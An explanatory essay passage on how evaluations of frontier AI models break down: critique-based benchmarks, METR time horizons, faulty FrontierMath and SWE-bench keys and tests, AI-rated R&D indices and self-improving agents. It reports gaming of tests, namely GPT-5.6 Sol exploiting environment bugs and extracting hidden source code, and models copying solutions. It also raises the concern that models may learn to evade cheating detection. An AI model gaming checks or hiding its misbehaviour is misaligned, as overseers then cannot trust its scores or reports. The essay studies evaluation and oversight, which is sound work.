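Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, apply similar ideas to capability evaluation. They consider a future in which people can no longer write hard enough questions or verify the answers. A person who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check a specific objection to one line of it. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, therefore counts an answer as correct if no critic has convincingly shown that it is wrong.

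They tried this on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2:

1. Each model writes a question in each of 44 fields and answers it. The question is admitted only if the answer survives criticism from every other model.
2. The other models try to answer it.
3. The author of the question either accepts an answer or points to a specific fault, and the two models may argue about it for up to five turns each.
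4. The remaining models vote on the claimed fault. If they are not unanimous, a person decides.

A statistical model then gives each language model one score for answering and another for posing hard questions and finding errors. If $\beta$ is the answering model's score and $\theta$ the difficulty of the question, the chance that the answer stands is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\theta)}}.$$

The calculation infers $\theta$ from the results, so nobody has to specify in advance how hard a question is. The answering scores agreed fairly well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

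Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the models in turn. The rankings hardly changed, even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, and their rank correlations with the original ones were between 0.98 and 1. This is limited evidence that weak adjudicators are reliable, because people had decided only 44 disputes about answers, while the ranking rested on 1,897 results. A poor adjudicator could have decided many of the 44 wrongly without changing the ranking much. The models' agreement with people on the disputed claims is better evidence. Marro and colleagues report that this agreement was consistent even for the weak models, but there were few disputed claims.

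The model that wrote each question accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers, so most answers never reached an adjudicator, and any errors it missed counted as correct work. GPT-5.4, used as a stand-in for ground truth, agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's judgements as a critic. But GPT-5.4 is also a language model and may miss the same errors.

The researchers also looked for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs in which both answers came from leading models. The low rate among leading models is encouraging, but they would also agree if they shared a mistake.

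### Where the procedures stop

All these methods need a small step that settles the question, and many tasks have no such step. Marro and colleagues give the examples of subjective judgements and claims that something exists when nobody can construct it. Irving and colleagues mention arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. The conclusion may still hold after one piece is refuted, so a debate can't settle the question by following a single line of argument. A formal proof that a computer can check doesn't always help, because someone still has to decide whether it proves the statement that matters.

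If there is a decisive step, the evaluator has to be able to judge it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. If the debaters reduce the dispute to one inference from three agreed premises, she may be able to check the logic without knowing what the terms mean. She can prepare for this more easily than for judging the whole proof, by practising on short inferences with known answers and counting her mistakes, although the steps in a real dispute may be harder.

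An evaluator who can't follow a step in the argument, and doesn't realise it, will still give a verdict. Gemma-3-4B gave one after every debate, although reading the debates had reduced its accuracy to about that of a coin toss.

Debate (Irving and colleagues) and critique-resilient benchmarking (Marro and colleagues) both try to stop an answer from passing because the evaluator didn't understand it. In debate, a system may argue that the question can't be settled in the time available, and the judge should reward it if it argues this convincingly. In critique-resilient benchmarking, a critic can object that an answer is too obscure to check, and if the objection succeeds, the answer loses even if it is right. These rules help when a debater or critic raises the problem. Otherwise they depend on the evaluator noticing what she doesn't understand. The human adjudicators in Marro and colleagues'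 experiment, who all had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, could skip any claim outside their competence, but only if they recognised it as such.

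## How evaluators of frontier models have found their limits

In 2026 several organisations that test the most capable AI systems found serious faults in their own tests. They noticed some faults because scores stopped rising or were implausibly high. They found others only when someone examined the test itself, often with help from AI systems like those being tested.

### Running out of hard tasks

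METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sums up a system's ability by its time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a system is expected to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, however quickly the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

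1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

To measure a system's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system usually fails. It had plenty for o3, one of the best models of 2025, whose horizon was about 110 minutes. But when METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR placed this at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, with a notice that measurements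 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR could see this limit in its own results, because if a system completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results fit a horizon of 30 hours about as well as one of 300. METR's staff could notice this without being able to do the tasks themselves or knowing how their own abilities compared with the model's. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks only in January. As of mid-August, its log of updates listed no new models since 8 May, though METR also has limited capacity and does not try to cover every release.

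### A score that depended on catching cheats

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

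| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that problem but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it needed most.

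Automatic scoring alone would have given METR the highest figure. METR knew not to rely on it because it uses language models and keywords to search the records of each run for cheating, and people then review the flagged runs. If this process missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR also worries that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

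Without a usable time horizon estimate, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This evidence is weaker than a measurement because a trend can't reveal a system that departs from it, and a model that cheats on one benchmark may have cheated on others.

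### Wrong answers in the key

In 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a test of several hundred original mathematics problems. Many of them would take a specialist hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

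On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results published on 12 June showed errors in 42% of the problems, about eight times the original estimate. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

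Epoch had added problems since 2024, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that expert reviewers had overlooked many errors. They would not have seen this in the scores at first, because the best models then solved less than 2% of the problems. A model that can't solve a problem fails it whether the answer key is right or wrong, so errors in the key noticeably affect scores only once models can find the right answers.

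By 2026 the effect could be large. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems, and Epoch corrected or removed 19 of them. If a right answer to any of those 19 would have been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

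The new answer key can't explain all of that rise. A score of 35% on the old set means about 17 or 18 right answers. Even if GPT-5.5 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have answered at most 30 of the remaining 43 correctly, or 70%. A change in the test conditions or ordinary variation between runs may account for the rest.

Epoch doesn't explain in its notices what prompted the review, so it is unclear whether strong models' answers had made anyone suspicious. According to the notices, AI systems helped find the errors, and Epoch relied on people to confirm them. As in critique-resilient benchmarking, those people had a specific objection to check.

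### Tests that rejected working code

The evaluator did notice something odd in the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from public projects. A system has to fix each reported problem by changing the program's code, and the change must pass tests that the system can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each.

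OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Most of the faulty problems had tests that depended on details the problem statement didn't mention. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name would fail. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole set, so a system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not much above the 80.9% at which progress had slowed.

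The models' successes were also suspicious. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter, `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included details of when the software's developers had introduced that parameter, apparently from release notes in its training data.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the problems. Each could reproduce details of some problem statements or of the original programmers' fixes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

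OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. This time the scores had not stalled. The best had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it carried out an audit like the earlier one:

1. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
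2. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher made the final decisions, and classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
3. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task separately. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the first count, or at least 105 of the 249 in the second. Some of these tasks probably had tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

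Models may have solved other tasks by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was less likely to find tests that accept bad code, because it examined only 138 tasks, all of which o3 often failed. A task whose tests passed faulty code every time would not have been among them. Auditing a model's failures is a good way to find a grader that is too strict, but finding a lenient one requires examining some of the passes too.

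None of these faults proves that the evaluators were less able than the systems. Engineers and mathematicians recognised the faults once they looked closely, so the obstacle was often the cost of checking. But the AI systems had become good enough at the tasks to help audit the tests. OpenAI now argues that stronger models make faults easier to find, and it used models to flag the SWE-bench Pro tasks that people then reviewed.

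### Which failures show in the scores

A test is saturated when its problems are no longer hard enough to separate the best systems, which all score near the top. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its yearly review of AI that tests intended to be hard for years now saturate within months. Evaluators can easily notice saturation, but they may find it much harder to detect that a grader no longer recognises right answers.

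Suppose three graders mark the same 100 problems. One never makes a mistake. Another has the wrong answer in its key for 20 of the problems, so it fails every right answer to them. The last accepts all right answers but also half of the wrong ones. If a system does equally well on the problems with faulty keys and the others, the graders would give these scores:

| Problems the system solves | Accurate grader | Grader with 20 wrong keys | Grader that passes half of wrong answers |
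|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Because of the wrong answer keys, a system that solves every problem scores only 80%. An evaluator might mistake this for a limit of the systems, but the stalled scores at least give her a reason to investigate, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

The lenient grader's scores rise to 100% as the systems improve, just as an accurate grader's would, so an evaluator can't tell from them that the grader is too lenient. Like any judge's pass rate, they could also rise because the systems' mistakes had become more convincing. The evaluator might then decide that the test was saturated and replace the problems instead of the lenient grader.

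METR has found signs that automatic tests can be lenient. In follow-up research, AI agents succeeded substantially less often when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of scoring it automatically.

Graders can also reach their limits while a test still has plenty of hard problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met at Harvard and spent two days intensively reviewing AI systems' proofs, although a typical proof takes half a year or more to review. The graders accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline. A two-day review may also miss errors that a slower one would catch.

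A program does most of the grading for Epoch AI's newer benchmark of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It checks proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, so nobody needs to know the solution beforehand or follow the proof. But AI systems translated 18 of the 68 problem statements into Lean, and Epoch acknowledges that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a translation is wrong, the program could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

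### When Claude rates Claude's work

Many tasks have no program that can judge the work, so some evaluators use language models instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a rotating panel of leading models to judge the work in GDPval-AA v2, the test with the most weight in its ranking. Changing the judges may spread out any bias toward models like themselves, but it won't remove mistakes they all make.

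In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, an AI at AL3 does large pieces of work under close direction, and an AI at AL4 "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

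Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, but found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic's own models rated Claude's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

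General leniency is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because a rater that always exaggerated Claude's role would have inflated the February figure too, if it assessed both months. But if Anthropic used a newer model for August, the change of rater could explain part of the rise. Even the same rater might have made more mistakes in August if Claude's reports of its work had become more polished and credited Claude with decisions that people had made.

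People could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings, as a check. They would need to know who made the important decisions, which may not be clear from messages and documents. Asking the staff has problems too. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees' use of the models provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

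Outside evaluators could do the checking. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could choose the sample themselves and ask the people involved what happened.

People also see very little of the work that Anthropic's AI agents do. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. This may be the only practical way to monitor some 30,000 agents at once. But if people look only at those 50 cases, they won't learn what the automated stages have missed. Reading a few randomly chosen unflagged records would give them some idea.

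### Replacing evaluators on a schedule

In these cases, evaluators replaced or repaired a test after finding it had failed. In mid-2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, most at the University of Cambridge, proposed replacing evaluators regularly instead. Their method, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, is for AI agents that improve themselves by editing their own code. These agents keep changes that raise their scores, so they stop improving once the evaluator can no longer tell good versions from better ones.

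The method lets the evaluators improve too, but changes them only at fixed points:

1. Between two checkpoints, the same evaluators score all the agents, so that their scores are comparable.
2. At a checkpoint, each current evaluator competes with challengers that the process has produced. All of them judge a fixed set of real examples with known answers.
3. A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. A tie leaves the current evaluator in place.
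4. The process deletes every score that the old evaluator gave, and the new one starts marking the agents again.

Deleting the old scores turned out to be important, because when Iacob and colleagues kept them in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the agents' ranking. Rescoring everything takes a lot of resources, so they lengthen the gaps between checkpoints as the process goes on.

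They tested the method on agents that write research papers, and had four AI reviewers decide which papers to accept. The reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from an agent developed this way, and 21.8% from one developed with a fixed evaluator at about the same cost. But acceptance by AI reviewers is weak evidence of quality. One reviewer accepted 2% of the first agent's papers and another accepted 81%. If each paper has one correct verdict, these two reviewers can't both have been more than about 60% accurate.

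The gains on mathematical proofs were small. The best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. However, the hand-designed system earned full marks on more of the problems, 55% compared with 48.3%.

Iacob and colleagues also used the checkpoints to correct their AI reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers, which the reviewers had accepted up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. At a checkpoint, the researchers collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting such papers. The known examples kept the new reviewer from rejecting everything. This made the reviewers stricter, but some of the AI-written papers they were rewarded for rejecting may have been good.

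The method depends on the examples with known answers, and Dorner and colleagues' theorem suggests that a weaker judge's verdicts can do little to replace them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these examples also limit what the evaluation can measure. If two evaluators judge all of them correctly, the process can't show which would be better on work harder than any of the examples. Someone would have to keep adding examples with known answers, preferably including mistakes by the latest systems. The results so far come from short runs, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the improvement continues in longer ones.

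Evaluators of frontier models could still borrow two of the rules. The first is to test a replacement before adopting it. Before recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI checked whether models had seen the tasks in training, but it audited the quality of the tasks only later. The second is to discard scores from the old test and measure the older systems again, which is not always possible. When METR (2026) moved to its larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.
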